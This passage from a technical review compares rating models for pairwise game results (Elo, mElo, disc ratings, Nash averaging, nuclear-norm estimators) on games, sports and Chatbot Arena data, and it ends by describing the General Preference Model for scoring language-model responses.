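| α_v against α_p | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| α_p against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against α_v | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings, while mElo₂ predicts the right one in all three. Over all eight programs, the total error in the win probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) falls from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with mElo₂. The root-mean-square error over the table's 56 entries is about 11 percentage points for Elo and 5 for mElo₂. The logistic loss falls from 1.41 to 1.27.

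These figures show that one plane can describe the table, but not that it predicts new games. The paper compares the fitted probabilities with the same results used to fit them and mentions no held-out matches. Eight programs form only 28 pairs, for which Elo has 7 free parameters and a rating plus one plane has up to 18, so we would expect the latter to fit much more closely.

The evidence for the cycle comes from few games. The 95% confidence interval for Zen's win rate against α_v runs from 23% to 88%, about the width expected from five games. If α_v is the stronger of the two, there is no cycle, and Elo's prediction for that pairing was correct.

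### Later tests on larger data

Tang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on eight datasets of real results, in which each method predicted every game before learning from it. Their vector model has four planes and no separate rating, so it differs somewhat from mElo. The table gives the average logistic loss, where lower is better and predicting 50% for every game scores 0.693. TrueSkill gives each player one rating and tracks how uncertain that rating is.

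| Data | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 |

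The vector model beats Elo on Go, chess and Hearthstone, but TrueSkill beats both on Go and chess, so cycles probably don't explain the vector model's gains over Elo on those two games. The extra coordinates clearly help only with the 27 types of Hearthstone deck. Statistical tests by Tang and colleagues reject the Bradley-Terry model on all eight data sets, but a model that is wrong can still predict better than a more flexible one.

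Their explanation divides the loss into two parts: the lowest loss that any fixed setting of the model could have achieved in hindsight, and the extra loss incurred while learning. For Elo, theory bounds the extra loss per game by a multiple of √(N/T) for N players and T games, even when the model is wrong and the players' skills change. No comparable guarantee exists for the vector model, whose loss is not convex. In the experiments, the extra loss dominated when players had fewer than roughly 2,000 games each. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 480 Go players with at least 5,000 games each, the vector model did beat Elo.

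The extra coordinates gave no gain on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from 129 language models, even though data was plentiful. The best losses in hindsight were almost the same for both rating models, so the extra coordinates could add little to predictions of the average voter's choice between two language models.

The vector model may be at a disadvantage because it has no rating. It has to learn even a plain ranking through vectors that start near zero, where the updates are small. The original mElo, which begins as Elo and adds to it, could do better on sparse data.

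Fitting more planes also requires more match results. Yan and colleagues used mElo to find the best strategy in games with cycles, such as simplified poker and the troop-allocation game Blotto. Their results improved as the number of coordinates per player increased to eight, but got worse at sixteen.

### Copies of a player

Ratings and vectors both describe a player relative to a population. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three programs in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. All three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding an identical copy of C changes nobody's ability, but it gives A a second bad matchup and B a second good one. A's rating drops to −63 points on the chess scale and B's rises to 63. Elo then predicts that A beats B about one time in three, although the actual probability is still 0.9.

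With one plane, mElo can still represent every win probability in the enlarged population. What changes is how it divides the scores between ratings and vectors. The following table works this out on the log-odds scale, with row averages as ratings:

| | One copy of C | Two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | −0.55, 0.55, 0 |
| Cyclic part, A against B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Cyclic part, B against C | 2.20 | 1.65 |
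| Cyclic part, C against A | 2.20 | 1.65 |

The vectors must change to compensate for the shift in the ratings. Someone who read them as a fixed profile of each program's style would conclude that A and B had changed. Copies can also affect predictions when the model has too few planes to represent all the cycles, because matchups that appear more often carry more weight in the fit.

The Elo ranking of the Go programs can depend heavily on the choice of opponents. Elo ratings fitted to the eight programs place α_p above α_v and α_v above Zen. The ratings published with the original results, which covered more opponents and unequal numbers of games, reverse this order, with Zen at 1888, α_v at 1655 and α_p at 1517.

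As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which rates players against a weighted population. The weights come from a game in which two opponents each choose a mixture of players, and the payoff is the average log-odds between the mixtures. In equilibrium, neither opponent can gain by changing their mixture. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the most evenly spread one. A player's rating is its average log-odds against this mixture. In the example, A, B and C each get a weight of one third. Adding a second copy of C splits C's third into two sixths and leaves all the ratings at zero.

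This protection has drawbacks. If one player beats everyone, it receives all the weight, and the others' ratings depend only on how they do against it. A tiny change in the data can also make the weights jump. Nash averaging rates players but does not predict the result for each pair, so it complements mElo's vectors but does not repair them. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) reports that Elo remained popular in machine learning despite its sensitivity to copies, and proposes another rating method that copies do not affect.

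## The disc rating and the difference between transitive and additive

Multidimensional Elo starts from a rating and adds planes to represent cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that the rating itself is often the problem. They say many real games are transitive, meaning the players can be ranked, but not additive, meaning the log-odds of a win can't be written as the difference between two players' ratings, so Elo can fail even when there is no cycle. Their disc rating gives each player two numbers and predicts matches with a single plane.

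### A ranking that Elo gets wrong

Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.9. The ranking 1, 2, 3 agrees with every comparison. But Tang and colleagues prove that Elo ranks players by their average win rate when all pairs meet equally often. Player 1's win probabilities add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and player 2's to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so Elo puts player 2 first. It predicts that player 1 beats player 2 with probability 0.46, although the true probability is 0.6.

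This game is transitive but violates strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition under which a higher-ranked player does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Player 1 ranks above player 2 but does worse against player 3. In games that meet the condition, Elo recovers the ranking if all pairs meet equally often and there is enough data, but it may not if the schedule is uneven. In a five-player example by Tang and colleagues, Elo puts the third-best player 3.7 log-odds points above the second-best, even with unlimited data.

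All additive scores meet the stricter condition, but so do some scores that aren't additive. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) had already given examples of stochastically transitive models that Bradley-Terry fits poorly.

### One plane gives either a ranking or a cycle

When the vectors lie in a single plane, their directions determine whether the players form a ranking or a cycle. Suppose no vector is zero and no two point in the same or exactly opposite directions. Each player then beats everyone whose vector is less than a half turn counterclockwise from its own.

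- If all the vectors fit within a half turn, number the players counterclockwise from one end. Everyone with a higher number lies less than a half turn counterclockwise, so each player beats all the later ones. This is a ranking.
- If the vectors do not fit within a half turn, number the players counterclockwise all the way round. No gap between neighbors can be as large as a half turn, since otherwise all the vectors would fit into the rest of the circle. Each player therefore beats the next one, and the last beats the first. This is a cycle through all the players.

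Bertrand and colleagues state the same criterion using the smallest convex polygon around the points. The game is cyclic if the origin lies inside the polygon and transitive if the origin lies outside. Their proof finds only a cycle of three players, but sorting the players by angle gives a cycle through all of them. Without the conditions on directions, a full cycle may not exist. For example, rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of rock has no cycle through all four players, because the two rocks tie and each beats only scissors.

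A plane can be "fully cyclic" and still be close to a ranking. Suppose 98 players are spread evenly between 10 and 170 degrees, and one more is at 270 degrees. The 98 can be ranked perfectly among themselves, but the extra player beats the top half and loses to the bottom half, which creates a cycle through all 99. A ranking with the extra player at the top agrees with 99% of the comparisons. The length of that player's vector doesn't affect the classification, so even a player whose vector is so short that they are nearly even with everyone can turn a transitive plane into a cyclic one.

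### At most one transitive plane

Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one plane in the normal form of a table of log-odds is transitive. If a plane is transitive, a rotation can make every player's second coordinate positive without changing any score. Two transitive planes would therefore give two lists of positive numbers, with one number per player. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products would give a positive total, but lists from different planes of the normal form are perpendicular, so the total must be zero.

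This argument uses only the format of the game's table. If one plane is transitive, the others must be cyclic, apart from borderline cases with ties, even if no players beat one another in a cycle.

### Strength and consistency

When all the second coordinates are positive, the ratio a/b ranks the players. Bertrand and colleagues call this ratio a player's strength, u, and the second coordinate b its consistency, so that

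s(i, j) = b_i b_j (u_i − u_j)

The two players' consistencies determine how large the stronger player's advantage is. High consistency raises a player's chances against weaker opponents and lowers them against stronger ones. If every player's consistency is 1, the model is Elo.

The following values reproduce the three-player example exactly:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.20 |
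| 2 | 1.05 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 is the strongest but has only a slight advantage over any other player, which the model represents as low consistency. These values are not unique, just as the coordinates of a plane are not. Strengths of 0.203, 0.186 and 0 with consistencies of 2, 11.84 and 1 give the same probabilities. They keep the order of the strengths but not the order of the consistencies, since player 1 is now more consistent than player 3.

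The algorithm finds the two lists a and b by turns:

1. Start with any nonzero values.
2. Hold b fixed and choose the a that best predicts the observed win rates, as measured by cross-entropy.
3. Hold a fixed and choose b in the same way, with a penalty that keeps the two lists close to perpendicular. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. If the vectors fit within a half turn, rotate them until every b_i is positive, and read off the strengths and consistencies.

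Each step fits one list while holding the other fixed. The score is linear in the list being fitted, so the step is a logistic regression with an added penalty. The fit uses only pairs that have met, and it can handle win rates of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. To add a plane, the algorithm keeps the earlier ones fixed and penalizes overlap with them.

Bertrand and colleagues also give a rule for updating the ratings after each game. A player's strength changes as in Elo, except that the step is multiplied by both players' consistencies. Consistency rises after a win over a weaker opponent or a loss to a stronger one, and falls after an upset.

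### Errors on hidden pairs

To test the disc rating, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairs in a matrix of win probabilities, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They first used artificial games whose log-odds mix an Elo game with a cyclic disc game. The table gives the mean squared error on the hidden pairs.

| Share of the Elo game | Elo | mElo, one plane | Disc rating, one plane | Disc rating, two planes |
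|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0000 | 0.0027 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 75% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0007 |
| 50% | 0.0360 | 0.0350 | 0.0340 | 0.0025 |
| 25% | 0.0630 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 | 0.0006 |
| 0% | 0.0790 | 0.0046 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The comparison is unfair to mElo, which could have represented all five games without error. In each game, the log-odds are a rating difference plus one plane, which is mElo's formula. The version tested here subtracts average win probabilities and fits a plane to the remainder without converting to log-odds, so it has an error even on a pure Elo game. The results are therefore evidence for working with log-odds, but little evidence about whether subtracting a rating first helps.

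The same caveat applies to the tests on real games, which used tables of results between game-playing programs. Averaged over all the games, the disc rating had lower errors than Elo and this version of mElo, and it used fewer numbers per player than mElo. The gains were largest on games considered cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game. Adding planes made predictions worse on randomly generated tables, as expected. It also didn't help on Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this.

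Tang and colleagues object that such tables differ greatly from real match records, which consist of single wins and losses and leave out most pairs of players. The disc rating's results on StarCraft II tournaments support this objection. The second number per player caused significant overfitting on that data, so Bertrand and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulls every player's consistency toward 1, and thus the model toward Elo. With the penalty, the disc rating could beat Elo, but by less than on the programs' tables.

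### The largest component in chess and StarCraft

The claim that real games are transitive is based mainly on the plane with the largest weight. For Go and AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft II agents), the vectors in this plane fit within a half turn. Bertrand and colleagues also examined 4.7 million online chess games between more than 40,000 strong players, and 1.7 million StarCraft II games between 20,000 players. They kept only pairs of players who had met often, to reduce noise. In chess, the plane was fully transitive for pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft looked less transitive even with more than 200 games per pair, although Bertrand and colleagues count both games as transitive.

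But a game can contain cycles even if its largest component is transitive. Suppose A has a score of 2 against B, C and D, each of them has a score of 2 against E, and A has a score of 4 against E. Suppose also that B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each with a score of 1, or a probability of 0.73. The normal form has a transitive plane of weight 6.3 and a cyclic one of weight 1.7. This game is transitive by Bertrand and colleagues' definition, despite the cycle among B, C and D.

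Human chess seems to have a similar shape. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion game records to count rock-paper-scissors cycles at different rating levels. Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and became rarer toward the top and bottom. The chess data of Bertrand and colleagues include only games between players rated above 2400 and opponents rated above 2200, so the two findings are compatible, and chess can fairly be called transitive only among the strongest players.

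### A transitive game with the wrong leading plane

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, show that the disc rating can also misrank a transitive game. Their example has four players, with these win probabilities:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 2.27 |
| Player 2 | 0.06 | – | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
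| Player 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | – | 0.81 | 1.68 |
| Player 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 | – | 0.93 |

The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 agrees with every comparison. Elo and the rating part of mElo wrongly put player 3 above player 2 because player 3 has the higher total. The disc rating does too, with strengths of 2.66, −1.05, 0.17 and −2.04 for players 1 to 4. It gives player 2 a 40% chance of beating player 3, when the true probability is 53%. The best single plane has to fit the lopsided matchups first, so it may predict the wrong favorite in a close one.

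The full normal form, with two planes, gets the ranking right. The counterexample shows that the leading plane can't be assumed to be the transitive component.

In a second example, five players have the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but neither plane of the normal form is transitive. Here Vadori and Savani decompose the win probability minus the loss probability instead of the log-odds. Some of the pairs are:

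| Pair | True value | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 1 against 5 | 0.01 | −0.34 | 0.35 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.01 | −0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 against 5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

In the first plane, player 1 beats 3, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 5 and 5 beats 1. The second plane narrowly reverses two of these four results, so the cycle disappears from the sum. The second plane is cyclic only because of player 4, whose values there are all 0.02 or less. Without player 4, it ranks the others in the order 2, 1, 5, 3. Vadori and Savani say such cases are rare, but this one shows that a cyclic plane does not imply a cycle in the game.

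### Ratings that depend only on who beats whom

To address this, Vadori and Savani treat the direction of each comparison separately from its size. A game without ties is transitive exactly when each player i can have a number Φ_i such that i beats j whenever Φ_i is greater than Φ_j. The number of opponents a player beats is one such Φ. A single plane with all second coordinates equal to 1 can then match the direction of every comparison, even if the exact scores need many planes. The smallest rank that matches all the directions, which they call the sign-rank, is therefore 2 for every transitive game without ties.

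Vadori and Savani's simplest method, hyperbolic Elo, takes the win probability minus the loss probability, x, and replaces it with tanh(βx)/β. It then fits Elo and reverses the transformation. Because tanh flattens out for large inputs, a large β makes a narrow favorite count almost as much as an overwhelming one, and the ratings come to depend on how many opponents each player beats. They prove that a large enough β always preserves the ranking of a transitive game without ties.

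In the four-player example, β = 7 gives ratings of 0.21, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.17, which are in the right order. But the predicted probabilities are much worse. Player 1 has a 57% chance against player 2 instead of 94%, and a 100% chance against player 4 instead of 73%. Methods that use only the direction of each advantage are also sensitive to noise in close matchups. Player 2 ranks second because of two 53% advantages, and distinguishing 53% from 50% takes roughly a thousand games per pair.

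For games with cycles, Vadori and Savani train a neural network that learns one transitive plane, several cyclic ones and the functions that turn their scores into probabilities. Their method prioritizes correctly predicting which player is favored. The transitive plane is meant to give equal ratings to players who share a cycle. In a sample of 20 AlphaStar agents, the network gave distinct ratings to the top seven, the same rating to the next 12, which formed one large cycle, and the lowest rating to the last agent.

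They compared the network with Elo, mElo and the normal decomposition, using three planes for every method except Elo and hiding 10% of the entries during training. Over all entries, the network picked the right favorite at least as often as any other method on all nine games, but it had been trained on 90% of those entries. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, on the hidden entries.

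| Game | Elo | mElo | Normal decomposition | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 86 | 89 | 89 | 85 |
| Blotto, small version | 54 | 94 | 88 | 94 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 92 | 91 | 92 | 85 |
| Kuhn poker | 80 | 90 | 91 | 84 |
| AlphaStar | 85 | 87 | 88 | 85 |
| Quoridor | 83 | 84 | 86 | 80 |
| Blotto | 75 | 91 | 91 | 85 |
| Go, small board | 80 | 85 | 86 | 79 |
| Hex | 93 | 89 | 91 | 85 |

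The network does worse than the normal decomposition on eight of the nine games and worse than Elo on five. It describes a known table compactly, but these results don't support using it for prediction.

### Cycles through every player

Vadori and Savani's samples also show that a whole game can be called cyclic even when a ranking predicts most of its results. Of the 81 samples, 67 contained a cycle through every player, including all those from tic-tac-toe and Hex. Yet Elo, which can only rank players, picked the right favorite in 92% of the hidden pairs in tic-tac-toe and 93% in Hex. A single upset can create such a cycle. If 100 players have a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, they form a cycle of 100, and the ranking still agrees with 4,949 of the 4,950 comparisons.

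The same data can therefore be labeled transitive or cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues count Go as transitive because its leading plane is transitive, but seven of the nine Go samples contain a cycle through all the players.

Calling a single plane "cyclic" describes the positions of its vectors but doesn't determine who beats whom once the other planes are added. Strang and colleagues call the planes trade-offs, which is the safer name. Finding actual cycles requires adding the scores from all the planes and checking the signs of the totals. In the example with B, C and D in the middle, the cycle is real because the transitive plane leaves those three players tied. In Vadori and Savani's five-player game, the cycle in the first plane disappears when the second is added.

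## Statistical estimators that do not fix the dimension in advance

Anyone fitting a vector model must choose how many planes to use. Lee and Chen avoid this choice by estimating the skew-symmetric score matrix S directly. They model matches as independent trials whose win probabilities come from S. With no other restriction, the best fit would give every pair its observed log-odds and predict nothing about pairs that never met, so Lee and Chen also limit the complexity of S.

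### A constraint in place of a rank

The limit applies to the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In a skew-symmetric matrix, the weight λ of each plane in the normal form occurs twice among the singular values, so

nuclear norm of S = 2 (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Lee and Chen require the nuclear norm of the score matrix S to be at most C n, where n is the number of items and C is a constant to be tuned. The rank counts the planes with nonzero weight, while the nuclear norm adds up their weights, so the constraint allows many weak planes alongside a few strong ones. It also covers low-rank models such as blade-chest, because C = B √(2k) is large enough if S has k planes and no score is larger than B.

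This choice makes the problem convex. A set of matrices is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. The nuclear norm of an average of two matrices is never larger than the average of their norms, so the constraint defines a convex set. Matrices with at most one plane do not form a convex set, because the average of two of them usually has two planes. The log-likelihood is also concave in the scores, so an uphill search reaches the best fit, as it does with Bradley-Terry. Makhijani and Ugander's proof that cyclic models lack this property doesn't apply here, because it concerns models with a vector per item, and here the unknowns are the scores themselves.

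The algorithm moves the scores in the direction that increases the objective, then restores the constraint by subtracting the same amount from every λ and setting any that would become negative to zero. A plane drops out when its λ is set to zero, so the number of planes left depends on the data and on C. On real data, Lee and Chen try 20 values of C between 0.1 and 10 and keep the one whose fitted model best predicts a validation set.

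### The error bound and what makes it optimal

Lee and Chen prove that, with a probability approaching 1 as n grows, the average squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most

κ C / √(n p)

Here κ is an unspecified constant and p is the lowest comparison rate of any pair. The product n p is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons per item. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons per item. For scores of a given size, C grows with the square root of the number of planes, so twice as many planes require twice as many comparisons per item to keep the same bound.

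The average is over all pairs, including those that were never compared. Such pairs can be predicted because the constraint links the scores, so each item's results against the same other items carry information about the missing comparison. The theorem requires p to be at least on the order of ln(n)/n. Below that level, the items probably split into groups with no comparisons between them. For 10,000 items, ln(n) is about 9, so the theorem can apply when each item has been compared with only about nine of the other 9,999.

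At this limit, though, the guarantee improves very slowly. With C fixed, the bound shrinks like 1/√ln(n), so halving it requires increasing the number of items from 1,000 to a trillion. If each pair instead has a fixed chance of being compared, quadrupling the number of items halves the bound.

Lee and Chen prove that the estimator is minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than that factor. For any method, some score matrix that satisfies the constraint produces an error of at least a constant times C/√(n p), or a fixed level if that is smaller, with probability at least 3/8. The proof assumes that C is at least √12 (about 3.5), which is larger than the value chosen for either real data set below.

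The method is optimal in the worst case but may not be best on typical data. If the scores are additive, Bradley-Terry can do better because it has far fewer parameters to estimate. The main theorem assumes that all pairs meet at similar rates, which tournaments violate because winners keep meeting one another. Without that assumption, the bound is larger by a factor of √(q/p), where q is the highest comparison rate. If some pairs meet 100 times as often as others, the factor is 10.

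The average error can be small even when the errors for particular pairs are large. A second theorem by Lee and Chen bounds the error of every pair, but it requires an exact low rank and much denser data, with p at least of the order of ln(n)/n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, p must be at least about 60% for 2,000 items.

### Simulations and match records

The simulations used 500 to 2,000 players, with scores made up of one to ten planes. The estimator's error fell with more players or denser comparisons, as the theory predicts, and was lower than Bradley-Terry's in every setting. The comparison favors the new method, because the random planes contained almost no ranking for Bradley-Terry to fit and the estimator was given the correct value of C.

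It was also slow. With 2,000 players, ten planes and sparse data, a fit took 4.7 hours on average, compared with about a second for Bradley-Terry.

The real data are professional matches in the *Heart of the Swarm* edition of StarCraft II and men's tennis matches from 2000 to 2018. Lee and Chen held out 30% of the matches for testing.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
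| Pairs that met in the training data | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen value of C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy of Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of Lee and Chen's estimator | 76.6% | 65.2% |

The test log-likelihood follows the same pattern. It is 11% closer to zero than Bradley-Terry's on StarCraft and 3% further from zero on tennis. The gain on StarCraft is large for data in which 98% of pairs never met. But Lee and Chen compare their estimator only with Bradley-Terry, so it is unclear whether the convex program predicts better than fitted vectors would.

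Lee and Chen attribute the tennis result to Bradley-Terry having fewer parameters. Another possible reason is that the constraint limits the ranking as well as the cycles. The row averages of S, which measure the players' overall strengths, cannot have a standard deviation above C/2. For tennis that is about 0.2, so a player one standard deviation above average in strength would have only about a 55% chance against an average player. Bradley-Terry has no such limit. Giving each player a rating that is exempt from the constraint might close the gap with Bradley-Terry.

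Lee and Chen also report that 70% of all triples of StarCraft players violate strong stochastic transitivity, according to the fitted probabilities. That share can include triples that are not cycles, because a perfect ranking can also violate the condition. If every score were drawn independently at random, with either sign equally likely, 75% of triples would violate the condition but only 25% would be cycles. Nearly all the StarCraft triples also include a pair of players who never met. The 70% is therefore weak evidence about how the game works.

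### A few shared adjustments in baseball

A different way to limit the parameters is to let many pairs share the same deviation from a ranking. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give each pair its own adjustment:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + θ_ij

A league of 15 teams has 105 pairs, and teams from different divisions meet only five to seven times a season, too few to estimate every θ_ij separately. The model therefore restricts θ_ij to 0, K positive levels and their negatives. It estimates K, the levels and the assignment of pairs to levels from the data. Teams can also share a skill level, so the model need not rank teams that are indistinguishable in the data. The model fixes all adjustments for one reference team at 0 so that changes in the ratings cannot be offset by changes in the adjustments.

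This keeps the number of distinct values small, but with K = 1 the model must still assign one of three values to each of the other 91 pairs. Lee and Chen describe the model as low-rank, but this is not generally true. For example, if all pairs among the other 14 teams have an adjustment of +θ₁ or −θ₁, the matrix of adjustments has rank 14, the highest possible for 15 teams.

Spearing and colleagues fitted the Bayesian model to American League seasons from 2010 to 2018. For 2018, the most probable number of levels was one. The season's results lowered the probability of no adjustments, which would leave only a ranking, from a prior of 14% to an estimated zero. In one case that went against the ranking, Baltimore won 11 of its 19 games against higher-ranked Tampa Bay.

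They then predicted a random 30% of each season's games from the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. The clustered model had the lowest logistic loss in all nine seasons. Averaged over the seasons, its loss was 0.047 lower than coin tossing's, compared with reductions of 0.017 for Bradley-Terry, 0.021 for blade-chest and 0.022 for the majority model of Makhijani and Ugander. A well-calibrated model would achieve the 0.047 reduction if every favorite had about a 65% chance of winning, and the 0.017 reduction if every favorite had about a 59% chance.

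These results are stronger evidence for pair-specific effects than a good fit to the training data would be. They don't show that the effects form cycles, since pair-specific adjustments can also make a ranking non-additive without creating cycles. None of the models included home advantage, although home games were fairly evenly balanced within most pairs.

The drawback is that each pair's adjustment has to be learned from that pair's own games. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that if a pair never met, the game results cannot improve on the prior for its adjustment. This matters little in a league where everyone plays everyone, but 98% of the StarCraft pairs would have adjustments that could not be learned.

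### Building the cyclic component from triangles

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, look for the particular cycles that produce a departure from additivity. Their outcomes are real numbers, such as goal differences, and the average for a pair serves as its score. They split the table of averages into transitive and cyclic components and describe the cyclic component as a sum of triangles. A triangle (A, B, C) of strength γ adds γ to A's average against B, to B's against C and to C's against A.

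Twenty teams form 1,140 triangles, but the cyclic component has only 171 free parameters, so the same component can be written in many ways. Singh and Davidov look for the version with the fewest triangles:

1. Estimate the cyclic component and mark the pairs where it differs significantly from zero.
2. Test whether ratings alone fit the data, and stop if they do.
3. Otherwise, add the triangles in which all three pairs are marked, then those with two marked pairs, then those with one. Stop as soon as the model passes the test.
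4. In the version used for the experiments, remove triangles that turn out to be unnecessary.

In a simulation with 20 items, 30 comparisons per pair and two hidden triangles, the method had a squared error of 0.72, close to the 0.69 achieved when the triangles were known. Using ratings alone gave an error of 6.6, and estimating every pair separately gave 6.3. But with few comparisons per pair, the method often failed to find the right triangles.

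That is a serious limitation for their example, the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, in which each pair of teams met twice. The outcome was the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each side's chances. The test rejected a model with ratings alone, and the procedure selected three triangles:

- Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham
- Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United
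- Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City

The evidence for these triangles is weak. The first step produced 54 triangles with one marked pair and none with more. Each pair of teams belongs to 18 triangles, so only three pairs were marked, each from two matches. The data therefore suggest three surprising matchups, but the third team in each triangle is much less certain. The lasso, a standard method for selecting a few effects from many, selected no triangles.

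One of the three triangles is not a cycle in the fitted model. Its estimated strength is 1.07 expected goals, but Manchester City's rating is 1.48 above Leicester's, so City remains the favorite over Leicester by 0.41 goals. The fitted order is City, Leeds, Leicester.

Detecting that ratings do not fit is easier than finding out why. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test based on the squared differences between the observed averages and the fitted rating differences. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, this test detected two hidden triangles 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the classical Kendall and Smith test, which counts cyclic triples. No test of this kind works if the compared pairs contain no closed loop, because ratings can then fit every observed average exactly.

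The test rejected the rating model in all nine NBA seasons studied, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.0002 in the other eight. A rejection shows that the averages are not additive, but a ranking may still exist. Changes in team strength during a season can also cause a poor fit.

Singh and Davidov then identify 12 "cyclical" teams in 2023–24 by looking for loops in which each team won at least half its games against the next. Pairs of NBA teams meet only about three times a season on average, and an even split counts in both directions, so chance alone would produce many such loops.

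### Items that were never compared

Lee and Chen estimate a table with one row per player. If a player has no matches, their row does not affect the likelihood. A row of zeros uses the least of the constraint and predicts a 50% chance of winning against everyone. In their experiments, they exclude players with no matches from the test.

The normal form splits the finished table into planes, and the largest planes can still give each player an embedding vector. Lee and Chen then refit each player's vector to that player's own results, holding the other vectors fixed, to bound the error for every pair. The same step could give a new player a vector after a few matches, without estimating the whole table again.

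For an item with no matches, predictions must come from measured features (covariates). *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) combines covariates with a split of preferences into a ranking part and a cyclic part, and Lee and Chen list covariates as a future extension. The neural version of blade-chest computes its vectors from features, so it can score a player who has no matches. This situation arises routinely with language models, because a newly written response has never been compared with anything and a model can score it only by computing a vector from its text.

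## The General Preference Model for language-model responses

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues uses a language model to compute a preference embedding for each response to a prompt. The comparisons between responses come from people or from language models acting as judges. The standard tool for scoring responses is a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single number, its reward. Developers train it on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry formula, then use it to pick the best of several responses or to train another language model. Because a reward is a single number, it cannot represent cyclic preferences. GPM replaces it with a short vector and compares two vectors with a skew-symmetric score.

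### Models that take both responses at once

Another way to allow cycles is to give a language model both responses together. PairRM, which Jiang and colleagues presented in 2023, joins the prompt and the two responses into one text, with markers between them, and predicts the winner from the last token. In the same year, Munos and colleagues instructed a model to answer 1 or 2 and took the score from its output for one chosen token. Because such a model handles each pair separately, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

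The drawback is that its output can depend on the order of the responses. These language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the first response affects how the model processes the second, but not the other way round. Developers usually randomize the order during training. Zhang and colleagues say the output is still highly asymmetric, though they give no figures. Running the model in both orders and taking the difference, as Gu and colleagues do with their smaller network, makes the score skew-symmetric but doubles the computation.

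The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of responses. Five responses form 10 pairs, and 100 responses form 4,950, which take 9,900 runs if the model processes each pair in both orders. GPM runs the language model once per response, so 100 responses take 100 runs. It still computes a score for every pair, but each score takes only a few multiplications.

In exchange, GPM must compress each response into a few numbers without using the response it will be compared with. A model that reads two proofs together can compare them at the step where they differ, but an embedding of a few numbers may not preserve that difference. Zhang and colleagues test GPM only against Bradley-Terry, so their results don't show whether, or by how much, encoding responses separately reduces accuracy.

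### One comparison, step by step

The paper describes the architecture, and the code in the team's model release, *General Preference Representation Model (GPM)* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), fills in some details. The final experiments may have used a somewhat different version. A comparison of responses i and j goes as follows:

1. The language model processes the prompt followed by response i. For each token it computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. GPM uses the hidden state of the last token, which can reflect the whole text.
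2. The embedding head, a single matrix, turns this hidden state into 2k numbers, two for each of the k planes.
3. GPM divides the resulting vector by its length, so every embedding has length 1. It then does the same for response j.
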